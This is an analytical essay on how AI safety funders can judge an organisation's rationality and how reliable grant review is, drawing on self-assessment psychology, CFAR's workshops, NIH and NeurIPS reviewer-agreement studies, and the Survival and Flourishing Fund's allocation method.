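Suppose an organisation's staff are 80% confident that a research plan is good when an outside researcher objects to it. They think this researcher would object to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. The objection should then lower their confidence to 50%, and a second, independent objection should lower it to 20%. If they instead think outsiders reason too poorly to tell good plans from bad, and would object to 60% of either, their confidence stays at 80% however many outsiders object.

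The staff have made no error of logic in the second case, but their conclusion depends on their opinion of the critics, which they may have formed from the disagreement itself. If so, they found the plan obviously good, inferred that anyone who rejects it must be a poor reasoner, and dismissed the rejection for that reason.

Hiring can make this worse. If each of five colleagues has an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw in the plan, the chance that at least one notices is 97%. If all five have learned to think about the problem the same way, so that they notice together or not at all, the chance is only 50%. An organisation that treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning will tend to reject the applicant who would have noticed the flaw, because that applicant seems confused at the interview.

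Staff are sometimes right to discount outsiders, though. According to Karnofsky's later account, most of the AI researchers who were indifferent to SI's arguments had never examined them. A funder should ask why staff discount a particular critic. Staff who can restate the critic's argument to the critic's satisfaction and say where it fails have a much better reason to discount it than staff who talk about how irrational most people are.

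### How well people rate their own abilities

Thousands of studies have compared people's opinions of their abilities with their performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies. Performance measures included test scores, grades and supervisors' opinions. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29.

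The results ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, to 0.63 for language competence. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of this difference. Language learners constantly find out whether they have used the right word, but people rarely find out whether the person they suspected was lying.

Self-ratings were also more accurate for some kinds of task than for others.

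| Comparison | Correlation in the easier case | Correlation in the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| A specific skill or a broad ability | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| A familiar task or an unfamiliar one | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| A simple task or a highly complex one | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Objective scoring or another person's opinion | 0.30 | 0.22 |

General rationality on a problem nobody has solved before is the harder case to judge in every row. The differences are suggestive at most, because the rows on familiarity and complexity each come from only two meta-analyses and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. None of the 22 meta-analyses covered rationality. The closest, *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (Freund and Kasten, 2011), found a correlation of 0.33 between people's estimates of their intelligence and their measured intelligence.

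If the correlation for general rationality is 0.18, people who rate themselves two standard deviations above average will be about 0.36 above it, or around the 64th percentile. Self-ratings would then predict rationality roughly as well as unstructured interviews predict job performance. Grant applicants also have a reason to exaggerate, which most participants in these studies did not.

A correlation between self-ratings and actual ability cannot show whether people rate themselves too highly, because it could be perfect even if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, studied overrating directly. They argued that unskilled people make mistakes and also fail to notice them, because noticing them takes the same skills. In tests of humour, grammar and logic, the bottom quarter of participants scored at the 12th percentile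 on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

Critics of this "Dunning-Kruger effect" think much of it is a statistical artefact. If self-ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with test scores, people at the 12th percentile will on average put themselves at about the 36th, and people at the 88th at about the 64th. This happens even if both groups have equally poor insight. If everybody also rates themselves a bit too highly, the worst performers will seem to greatly overrate themselves and the best will seem fairly accurate. In 2020, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested the effect using intelligence tests and concluded that it was mostly an artefact of this kind.

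Dunning and Kruger had defended their explanation in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which found that poor performers still overrated themselves in everyday settings and when they had an incentive to be accurate. The incentive result makes it less likely that they were merely boasting, but it doesn't answer the critics, because an incentive would not remove a statistical artefact. Funders don't need to settle the dispute, because a weak team may well describe itself in much the same terms as a strong one whichever side is right.

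### Whether able people see their own biases

SI's staff had studied cognitive biases for years, but this may not have made them better than most people at spotting their own. In a related study in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave people short descriptions of biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They then asked participants how prone they and the average person were to each bias. People generally thought they were less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. This blind spot was larger among people with higher scores on college admission tests and on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

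West and his colleagues pointed out that people of higher ability are less prone to most biases, and that the blind spot is an exception. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on Less Wrong, corrects some readers who took that exception to mean that clever people are more biased.

A later team found no such link with ability, but both teams had relied on participants to report their own test scores. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested participants' ability themselves in two experiments with 1,057 American and Canadian adults. In the first, participants rated other people's bias at 4.73 on average and their own at 4.20, on a scale from 1 to 7. The size of this gap correlated weakly with ability in both experiments (0.20), which means ability accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's blind spots.

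Able people might also be right to think they are less biased. Mandel and colleagues checked this in their second experiment by testing 404 people on six biases. Those with higher ability were less prone to three of them: anchoring, judging a decision by its outcome, and accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. But people who claimed to be much less prone to a particular bias than others were not detectably less prone to it, except for the halo effect, which is letting one good quality influence the judgement of other qualities. For a funder, a team's ability is therefore some evidence that it avoids certain biases, but its claim to avoid them is almost no evidence.

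Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot comes partly from how psychologists ask the question. Participants read that people in general have the bias, so they can reasonably infer that the average person has it, but they learn nothing about themselves. If Mandel and colleagues are right, people may have less of a blind spot than psychologists thought. Their ratings of themselves would still be poor evidence, though. After participants in the first experiment read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves as better than average, 58% still thought objective measures would confirm their ratings of themselves, and more than a fifth thought the measures would be more favourable.

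Myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments and evidence for what one already believes, is the bias most likely to keep a mistaken organisation from noticing its mistake. Stanovich (2013) reports that it has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with higher cognitive ability were no less one-sided.

A funder could adapt this task by asking several staff members to list separately the best reasons for and against the organisation's main plan. If none of them mentions an objection that outside experts consider serious, the organisation probably hasn't absorbed it. A good list is weaker evidence of good judgement, because staff can guess what the funder wants and can know an objection well without giving it any weight.

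### Whether rationality tests predict success

Psychologists can test some parts of rationality without asking people to rate themselves. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a 20-part test of rational thinking. In *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition*, Roberts and Matthews describe another test that measures six biases. The research organisation MITRE and the Educational Testing Service developed it for an American government programme that used video games to train intelligence analysts.

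A funder could give such a test to an organisation's staff, but people who have read a lot about biases will recognise many of the questions. A high overall score could also hide myside bias, which has so little to do with intelligence that someone who is excellent at probability puzzles may be no better than average at giving up a favourite theory.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff provided some of the best evidence that these tests predict anything outside the laboratory. In 2007 they gave 360 people seven decision-making tasks, such as ignoring money already spent and judging how confident to be in an answer. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so there seems to be a loose general skill. Those with higher overall scores reported fewer of the misfortunes that good decisions tend to prevent, from missing a flight to losing a home. The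 correlation was about 0.3, and some of the link remained after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and social background.

Karnofsky wanted worldly success as proof of rationality, and Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly. If the correlation is about 0.3, Muehlhauser had a good case about individuals. People in the top 2% for decision-making would on average do only 0.6 standard deviations better in life than the average person, which is around the 73rd percentile. Likewise, someone whose life has gone exceptionally well is probably only somewhat better than average at making decisions, so a founder's wealth is weak evidence of good judgment.

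But SI's supporters made a claim about a group, and luck matters less to the average of a group. Suppose 20 people are all two standard deviations above average in decision-making. Their average success should be 0.6 standard deviations above the general population's, with a standard error of about 0.2. The chance that they would do no better than the general population is about 1 in 400. So even if decision-making only weakly predicts success, a group's lack of success can be strong evidence against a claim that the whole group is exceptional. The calculation assumes that the members' luck is independent and that they were trying for the kind of success the funder measures. People who take a charity's salary have often given up a chance to get rich, so a funder should look at whether they achieved their own aims.

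The study measured how well people avoided mishaps, by their own account, rather than whether they won awards or built companies, achievements that depend much more on ambition, talent and a good start in life. So a team's avoidable blunders are probably better evidence about its rationality than a lack of prizes. By that standard, SI's neglect of its bank accounts counted against it more than its failure to invent a commercial product.

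### The attempt to teach it at CFAR

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser says he helped launch CFAR partly because SI's people needed to become more rational themselves. CFAR went on to run four-day workshops that taught techniques for thinking and working better.

Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* examines whether CFAR's workshops changed the people who attended. CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by more than chance would easily explain. On average, participants were happier, more satisfied with their work and more conscientious. They also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their income and working hours did not change.

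The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how often people said they planned their projects well. The next largest, 0.41, was in whether they felt their emotions helped them reach their goals. Keys trusted these two results less than others of similar size, because the workshop had taught participants which answers were desirable.

Nearly all the measures were self-reports, which a funder has reason to distrust. The exceptions were tests of four reasoning errors. On a logic puzzle, 34% of those tested before the workshop gave the right answer, compared with 43% of those tested afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. CFAR would have needed about 450 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and it had about 60. On the other three tests, participants showed no clear bias even before the workshop, so there was nothing to improve. The study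 therefore doesn't show whether CFAR made anyone reason better, and Keys says that the accuracy of participants' beliefs was not its focus. It did find a small increase in people's confidence that they could overcome challenges. If staff became more confident without becoming more accurate, their organisation's mistakes would be harder to correct.

The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Participants might therefore have improved anyway, or signed up when their lives were going unusually badly. Keys looked for signs of both. People who answered the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six, though one would expect them to have improved more if they were steadily improving for other reasons. He also asked CFAR's staff, without explaining why, whether people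 tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, and on average they said slightly high. He then checked whether the people who had benefited least were failing to reply. CFAR chased those who had not replied from the last two workshops, which raised the response rate for those workshops to 88%, and the average improvement for them was the same as for the whole sample. These checks are sensible and the last is quite convincing, but the staff's impression of when people arrive is a poor substitute for a control group.

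CFAR had already run a small randomised trial in 2012. It also interviewed participants about intellectual topics before the workshop and scored how well they reasoned, but the scoring was unreliable and took a lot of work, so it dropped the interviews. A member of the control group later complained that CFAR had never reported the trial's results, and CFAR agreed that it should have. Keys does say the trial, like the 2015 study, found increases in emotional stability and in people's confidence in their abilities.

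CFAR's leaders have since become more critical of its early years. They now think staff sometimes claimed more authority about how to reason than they deserved, and that staff paid most attention to participants who might help with AI risk. One leader recalled trying to claim that CFAR was run in the most rational way possible, and feeling obliged to respond whenever someone publicly suggested a better way. She no longer makes that claim. Her experience shows how a reputation for rationality can make ordinary advice feel threatening.

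CFAR resumed its main workshops in November 2025 after a three-year gap, now with part-time instructors. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reports that the first one went quite well. A second followed in Texas in January, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another near San Francisco for the autumn. The leadership's favourite signs that a workshop is going well include new friendships, frank conversations and a lively atmosphere. Participants may value these, but a funder can't use them to tell whether anyone's judgement has improved.

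### Training that events can score

The Good Judgment Project avoided CFAR's main difficulty by testing people on questions whose answers later became known. The project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a president leaving office by a certain date. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a course on probability and common errors, which took less than an hour. Welton Chang and his colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones over the four years.

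The trial is much stronger evidence than CFAR's study that training can improve judgement, because it had a control group and did not rely on participants' opinions of themselves. But the improvement was modest and applied to questions that events would usually settle within months. Nobody knows whether an hour or a year of training would help someone choose a research programme for AI systems that do not exist yet.

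### Scored forecasts

An organisation can use the same kind of test on itself. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always answers 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. Someone who is right just as often but always answers 95% averages about 0.18, which is worse because they are overconfident.

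A funder needs a lot of forecasts to learn much from them. If a team gives 20 events an 80% chance each and only 13 happen, that could be bad luck, because a perfectly calibrated team would do that badly about 9% of the time. If the team gives 100 events an 80% chance each and only 65 happen, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

The funder should also compare the team's forecasts with other people's forecasts on the same questions. A team can get an excellent score by forecasting things everyone already knows, and it can be perfectly calibrated while knowing only how often such events usually happen. For an AI safety organisation, useful questions might include what the next generation of models will be able to do, or whether a regulator will adopt a rule by a certain date. Regularly beating well-informed outsiders on such questions shows that a team understands something they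 do not, but not that it can invent a safety technique or manage a staff of 20.

### Predictions about the organisation's own projects

Forecasts about an organisation's own work are closer to what a funder wants to know. Before each project, staff could write down what would count as success and how likely they think it is, and give the record to someone outside the organisation. Donors to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had no such record to check.

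Serious overconfidence would soon be visible. If an organisation gives each of 12 projects a 70% chance of success, and those estimates are accurate, five or fewer will succeed only about 4% of the time. The figure is higher if the projects' outcomes are linked, for instance because they all need the same computer cluster.

Staff can influence these results in ways they cannot influence an election. They can make a project count as a success by lowering its quality, or give low estimates and then easily beat them. An outsider who knows the field could estimate the same chances from the written proposals. If the outsider does as well as the staff, the staff have shown no special insight into their own work. An organisation that attempts nothing difficult can also have an accurate record, so the funder has to consider what the organisation attempted as well as how well staff predicted the results.

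### Published mistakes

An organisation's list of its own mistakes is evidence that it is willing to admit them, but a long list may mean either that its staff are very honest or that they make many mistakes. The funder can learn more by comparing the list with mistakes that outsiders have found independently.

If outsiders find ten mistakes and six are already on the organisation's list, the organisation has probably published about 60% of its mistakes. If only one is on the list, the funder should assume there are many more. The estimate will be too high if the same mistakes are easy for everyone to find. Missed deadlines, for example, are easier to find than most flawed assumptions. A mistake that staff found and disclosed before anybody complained is better evidence of self-criticism than one they admitted after a critic published it.

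### Changes made after criticism

Evidence that an organisation has changed its plans is most relevant to the worry that staff dismiss their critics. A funder could pick three or four serious criticisms from the past few years and ask what the organisation did about each, and when. Dated documents are better than memories, because people easily come to believe they agreed with a critic all along.

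Staff who make a change after criticism may have been persuaded, or they may have wanted to please a donor, particularly if the critic controls a large budget. A new website is weaker evidence of persuasion than giving up a theory that made the founder's name, because it takes much less humility. An organisation can also be right to change nothing. If it changes nothing, the funder should look for a written reply that deals with the objection, and ask the critic whether it does.

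## Whether funders and their advisers judge reliably

A funder that distrusts an organisation's opinion of itself should be just as careful with its own. Another qualified person might have rated the same team differently, in which case the decision depends on who happened to read the application. Or several qualified people might agree and all be wrong about how the project will turn out. Researchers have studied both problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which spends billions of dollars a year on medical research, and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

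### Whether reviewers agree

NIH usually has three scientists score an application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A larger panel then discusses the better half of the applications and gives final scores. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

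*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, compared four panels. Two of them gave an application from "Wu" (a pseudonym) such poor first scores that they never discussed it. A third panel discussed it and gave it 20 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). No other application had a better average.

Discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.67, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to slightly below zero, but this result is shaky because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. The transcripts suggest how discussion could have both effects. In one meeting, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. Another panel might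 have interpreted a 4 differently. Grantmakers who agree after a meeting may therefore have learned more about each other than about the applicant, so a funder should collect their scores before they talk.

NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them at the first attempt, so these results only show how well reviewers tell very good proposals from good ones. Reviewers find it easier to recognise a weak proposal. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the best ones.

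Statisticians call the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications the scores' reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 scientists reviewing each. It estimates that three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.2, which implies a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and reports a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review.

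| Reviewers averaged | NIH study | Least reliable Norwegian funder | Most reliable Norwegian funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The Norwegian figures are probably higher partly because those funders received weak applications as well as strong ones. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers differed by the fewest points also had the least reliable scores, because its applications all scored about the same. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree, but their scores won't help a funder choose between proposals.

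Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that funders would reduce disagreement among reviewers by only about 1.5% if they corrected for every difference in how harsh or lenient reviewers are. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, possibly because their knowledge gives them more to disagree about.

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, is closer to AI safety. In 2021 its organisers secretly sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). If both had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A paper that one committee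 rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

The committees did worst at picking out the very best work. One chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25. Three papers were on both lists, when chance alone would have produced about one. Hits-based funders are looking for similarly exceptional projects.

### Whether ratings predict results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha provided some of the best evidence that reviewers know something useful. In 2015 they compared the scores of 137,215 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' results. Among applicants with similar publications, experience and institutions, a score about ten points worse on a 100-point scale was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants'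 CVs. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* cites another economist, Lars Lefgren, who concluded that reviewers do have some insight on average.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

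Both teams can be right. The average grant led to 291 citations, so 15% fewer means a loss of about 44, but the standard deviation was 574, more than ten times that loss. NIH gains a good deal from a small advantage on each grant because it makes thousands of them, whereas a funder deciding on one organisation learns very little from a somewhat better score.

Neither team could examine the applications that NIH rejected. Projects without money produce few results, and nobody can tell how much of that is due to a poor idea rather than the lack of money. Studying only funded projects makes reviewers look worse than they are, just as studying only existing staff can underrate a hiring test. If ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with results across all applications, and the funder supported only the top fifth, the correlation among funded projects would be about 0.2. The ratings would then explain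 4% of the variation in results instead of 16%. Working backwards, the 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues found ratings to explain is consistent with a correlation of about 0.2 across all applications, which is still weak. This calculation assumes that ratings work as well on poor applications as on good ones.

Citations may also make reviewers look like better judges than they are. The scientists who score proposals work in the same fields and follow the same fashions as those who cite papers, so a high score may partly predict popularity.

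Conference papers avoid the problem of rejected applications, since authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, when they had organised the conference. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, however, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

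Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that NIH could pick out the best fifth of applications and choose among them at random. The 43-reviewer study also proposed a lottery, after a first review to remove weak proposals. Coefficient Giving, which says it is shorter on staff than on money, could respond to the same evidence by simply spending less time ranking applicants who have already passed a careful check. It would still need the check, because some AI safety projects can do harm. Unlike NIH reviewers, AI safety grantmakers also interview applicants and call their former colleagues, so they may be better at ranking finalists than these studies suggest.

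### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging more reviewers' scores makes a rating more stable, but it reduces only the errors that differ between reviewers. In the table below, each reviewer scores a project out of 100 with a personal error of about 20 points, and reviewers from the same community share a bias of about 10 points. The typical total error is the square root of (shared bias² + personal error² / number of reviewers). Splitting the reviewers evenly between two communities with unrelated biases halves the shared bias² term.

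| Reviewers | All from one community | Half from each of two communities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 7.1 |

Sixteen reviewers from two communities judge more reliably than any number of reviewers from a single community. A funder with four similar advisers will usually gain more from adding one with a different background than from adding a fifth of the same kind.

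A funder cannot detect a bias its advisers share by checking whether they agree, because the bias itself makes them agree. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Forscher and colleagues found a possible case of this at NIH. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. They agreed least about the significance of the research, where it took at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting each investigator's publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but may not be a good guide to the project. AI safety funders who all admire the same founder may likewise be judging by the founder's CV.

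### Assessors who know the applicants

AI safety is a small field, and the people who understand a project best have often worked with the people running it. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants in AI safety, worked at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) until February 2024. A month later the fund turned CAIP down. A former employee knows things about an organisation that no application would reveal, but may also feel loyal to it or have left on bad terms.

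Funders sometimes create such ties on purpose. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board with the 2017 grant. The seat let him watch the organisation from inside, but it also made him partly responsible for its performance, which is an awkward position for someone assessing a grant.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area, but also more biased about them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers may choose worse projects. But the NIH reviewers were judging work close to their own, and the balance could be different when a reviewer is judging a friend.

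A former colleague can judge a team more accurately than a stranger if the colleague's bias is small enough. Suppose the stranger has no bias but a random error of 20 points, while the colleague has a random error of only 10 points and a bias of 10 in the team's favour. The colleague's total error is then about 14 points, so the colleague is the better judge. With a bias of 20 points, the colleague's total error would be about 22, and the stranger would be better. But even a bias of 10 points can decide the choice between this team and one that nobody on the funder's staff knows, because the unknown team would have to be 10 points better to get the same rating.

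Bias of this kind also affects who applies. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural college who sees a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. That person would never apply, so the funder could not discover the loss by reviewing its own decisions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers adjust for it, but doesn't show them how much to adjust. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* ends with an example. Its writer, who advises AI safety projects on raising money, discloses that some of these projects and some of the writer's friends have had grants from the funders under review, including funders the writer criticises. A reader can treat the praise with some caution and give a bit more weight to the criticism. Funders can go further and ask someone without the connection to make the decision, while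 still using what the connected person knows.

### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP and had earlier organised grant competitions for homelessness services, made the most detailed recent criticism of how AI safety funders decide. In June 2025 he looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at five of the field's main funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. A few had worked for ordinary charities, but he found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He also complained that criteria were missing and that rejected applicants seldom got a detailed explanation.

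All five funders had turned CAIP down, and it had stopped operating because it could not pay its staff. Green-Lowe also believed that funders gave far too much to research and too little to advocacy, which was CAIP's work. He sent the funders a draft, and several people corrected details, but none of this changed his main argument.

He published the letters he had received. Open Philanthropy's letter was polite and fairly specific, but gave no scores. The funder praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and considered its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It also explained that it held lobbying groups to an especially high standard, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but it weighed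 them "holistically". Longview replied only that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The five refusals are strong evidence against CAIP if each funder investigated it separately, but they may amount to one or two opinions if several funders asked the same few people in Washington.

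Individual grantmakers defended their methods to Green-Lowe. One feared that applicants would chase whatever the funder counted, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with minor congressional staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder can also score the quality of meetings, and can overrule the total if it explains why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, which is wrong, since many foundations publish scoring guides. The manager added that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. This is a reasonable defence, because a single guide could give everybody the same bias. The fund did score applications from −5 to +5 and, by its own account, approved those with an average above 2.9, but it had no guide to what earned a 3. Another grantmaker had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk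 of catastrophe, but came to think this too difficult to do properly.

Green-Lowe probably expects too much from written criteria. NIH has written criteria, a nine-point scale and long experience, yet its reviewers barely agree. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements. Green-Lowe's old scoring guides worked well because they covered things judges could count, such as apartments. Hiring people from traditional foundations might therefore make AI safety funders quicker and clearer with applicants without making them much better at predicting which projects will succeed.

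His argument for written reasons is stronger. If a grantmaker records a low score for political skill, CAIP can dispute it, and the funder can check years later whether low scores went with poor results. Neither is possible with only an overall impression. Structured interviews should also help somewhat, even where the answers are hard to score.

Some critics want the opposite of what Green-Lowe wants. The *Opinionated Review* argues that Open Philanthropy already relies too much on credentials and other outward signs of merit, and should hire people who can judge difficult conceptual research for themselves. A guide that gave points for publications and years of experience would increase that reliance. The *Opinionated Review* also complains that outsiders could not tell what Longview was doing. A Longview grantmaker agreed that there wasn't great public evidence of its usefulness, and offered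 to share much more with people seriously considering giving over $100,000, or advising someone who was. That offer helps large donors, but would give rejected applicants no information.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, uses several advisers, called recommenders, in an unusual way. Someone who helped run the process explained it in the comments on the *Opinionated Review*.

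Each recommender first marks the proposals they want to investigate and discloses any conflicts of interest. The other recommenders vote on whether a conflict is serious enough to exclude that person from a decision. Recommenders then investigate, read each other's notes, and draw a curve for each organisation showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The software does not allow a curve to rise, so an organisation's second $100,000 can never be rated above its first. It then allocates the money dollar by dollar, each time to the organisation with the highest estimate for its next dollar, until the money runs out.

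The table gives a simplified example in which two recommenders each direct $300,000. The numbers are the value each one puts on an organisation's first, second and third $100,000.

| Organisation | First recommender | Second recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 8, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| C | 4, 3, 1 | 12, 9, 5 |

The first recommender's three highest values are 10, 8 and 6, so A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000. The second recommender's are 12, 9 and 5, so C gets $300,000. If the fund had averaged the two sets of values before dividing the money, each organisation would have received $200,000. An organisation that one recommender thinks exceptional and the other thinks ordinary gets more when each recommender directs a separate share.

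One enthusiastic recommender can fund a project in full, which suits hits-based giving because reviewers so rarely agree about the best work. However, a mistaken enthusiast can fund a bad project in the same way. As a partial safeguard, the fund shows recommenders a chart of where they disagree most, so that they can discuss those cases in their meetings. They don't have to reach a common score, which should reduce the pressure to conform that Pier and colleagues saw in the NIH panels. The fund could learn more by saving each recommender's curves from before the meetings and later checking whether the discussion had improved them.

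The process cannot remove a bias that all the recommenders share, and excluding someone with a conflict of interest depends on the votes of colleagues who may have similar ties. The fund also lets another group make quick early grants, known as speculation grants, and rewards its members for predicting what the recommenders will favour. This keeps the two stages consistent, but it doesn't reward them for finding projects that turn out well.

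The *Opinionated Review* calls the process excellent for organisations but too laborious for individuals who need small sums. Lightcone Commons, a fund that announced its first round in 2026, uses the same process with a shorter application and plans four rounds a year.

### Outside referees, independent funders and AI tools

Outside referees are cheap compared with most grants to organisations. Pier and colleagues paid each NIH reviewer $500, plus travel, to assess six applications and attend a meeting. At that rate, a dozen reviews of one application would cost about $1,000. AI safety experts may charge more, but even ten times as much would be 1% of a $1 million grant. The bigger drawback is that reviewing takes experts away from research. A funder could use a dozen referees for its largest grants and two or three for the rest, with at least one from outside its own circle.

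Applicants also benefit from having several funders, because one mistaken refusal need not leave a good project unfunded. If each of five funders independently accepts 40% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, a good project has a 92% chance of being funded by at least one. But a bad project's chance also rises, from 10% to 41%. This matters much more if bad projects do damage, as a clumsy political campaign might, than if they only waste money. Funders should therefore tell one another about specific dangers they have found, but keep their general opinions to themselves until the others have decided.

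In practice, AI safety funders are less independent of one another than this. Coefficient expects to supply more than half of the field's money in 2026, and some funders give money to other funders.

A language model could serve as another reviewer. Manifund's Manival already evaluates grant proposals, and FutureSearch has used AI agents to forecast what projects will achieve. Averaging a model's scores over many runs on the same proposal removes the random variation between runs but leaves any bias in the model, as in the table of human reviewers. If the model was trained on the same online discussions of AI safety that grantmakers read, it may share their bias. A funder that wants an independent opinion should record the model's score before its staff see it, so that it doesn't influence their own scores, and later compare both with the results.

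AI tools could also help with the simpler problem of applications that nobody reads. On Manifund, an applicant may never get the attention of any expert with a budget. The *Opinionated Review* suggests that each expert describe their interests and let a language model send them matching proposals every week. The expert would still make the judgement, so a poor match would waste only a few minutes.

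Funders can measure how reliable they are by giving a tenth of their applications to two separate teams, as NeurIPS did with its papers in 2014, and counting how often the teams disagree. A small funder would have too few applications to learn much alone, but several funders could pool their results. Even with the 166 papers in the NeurIPS test, Cortes and Lawrence could only estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

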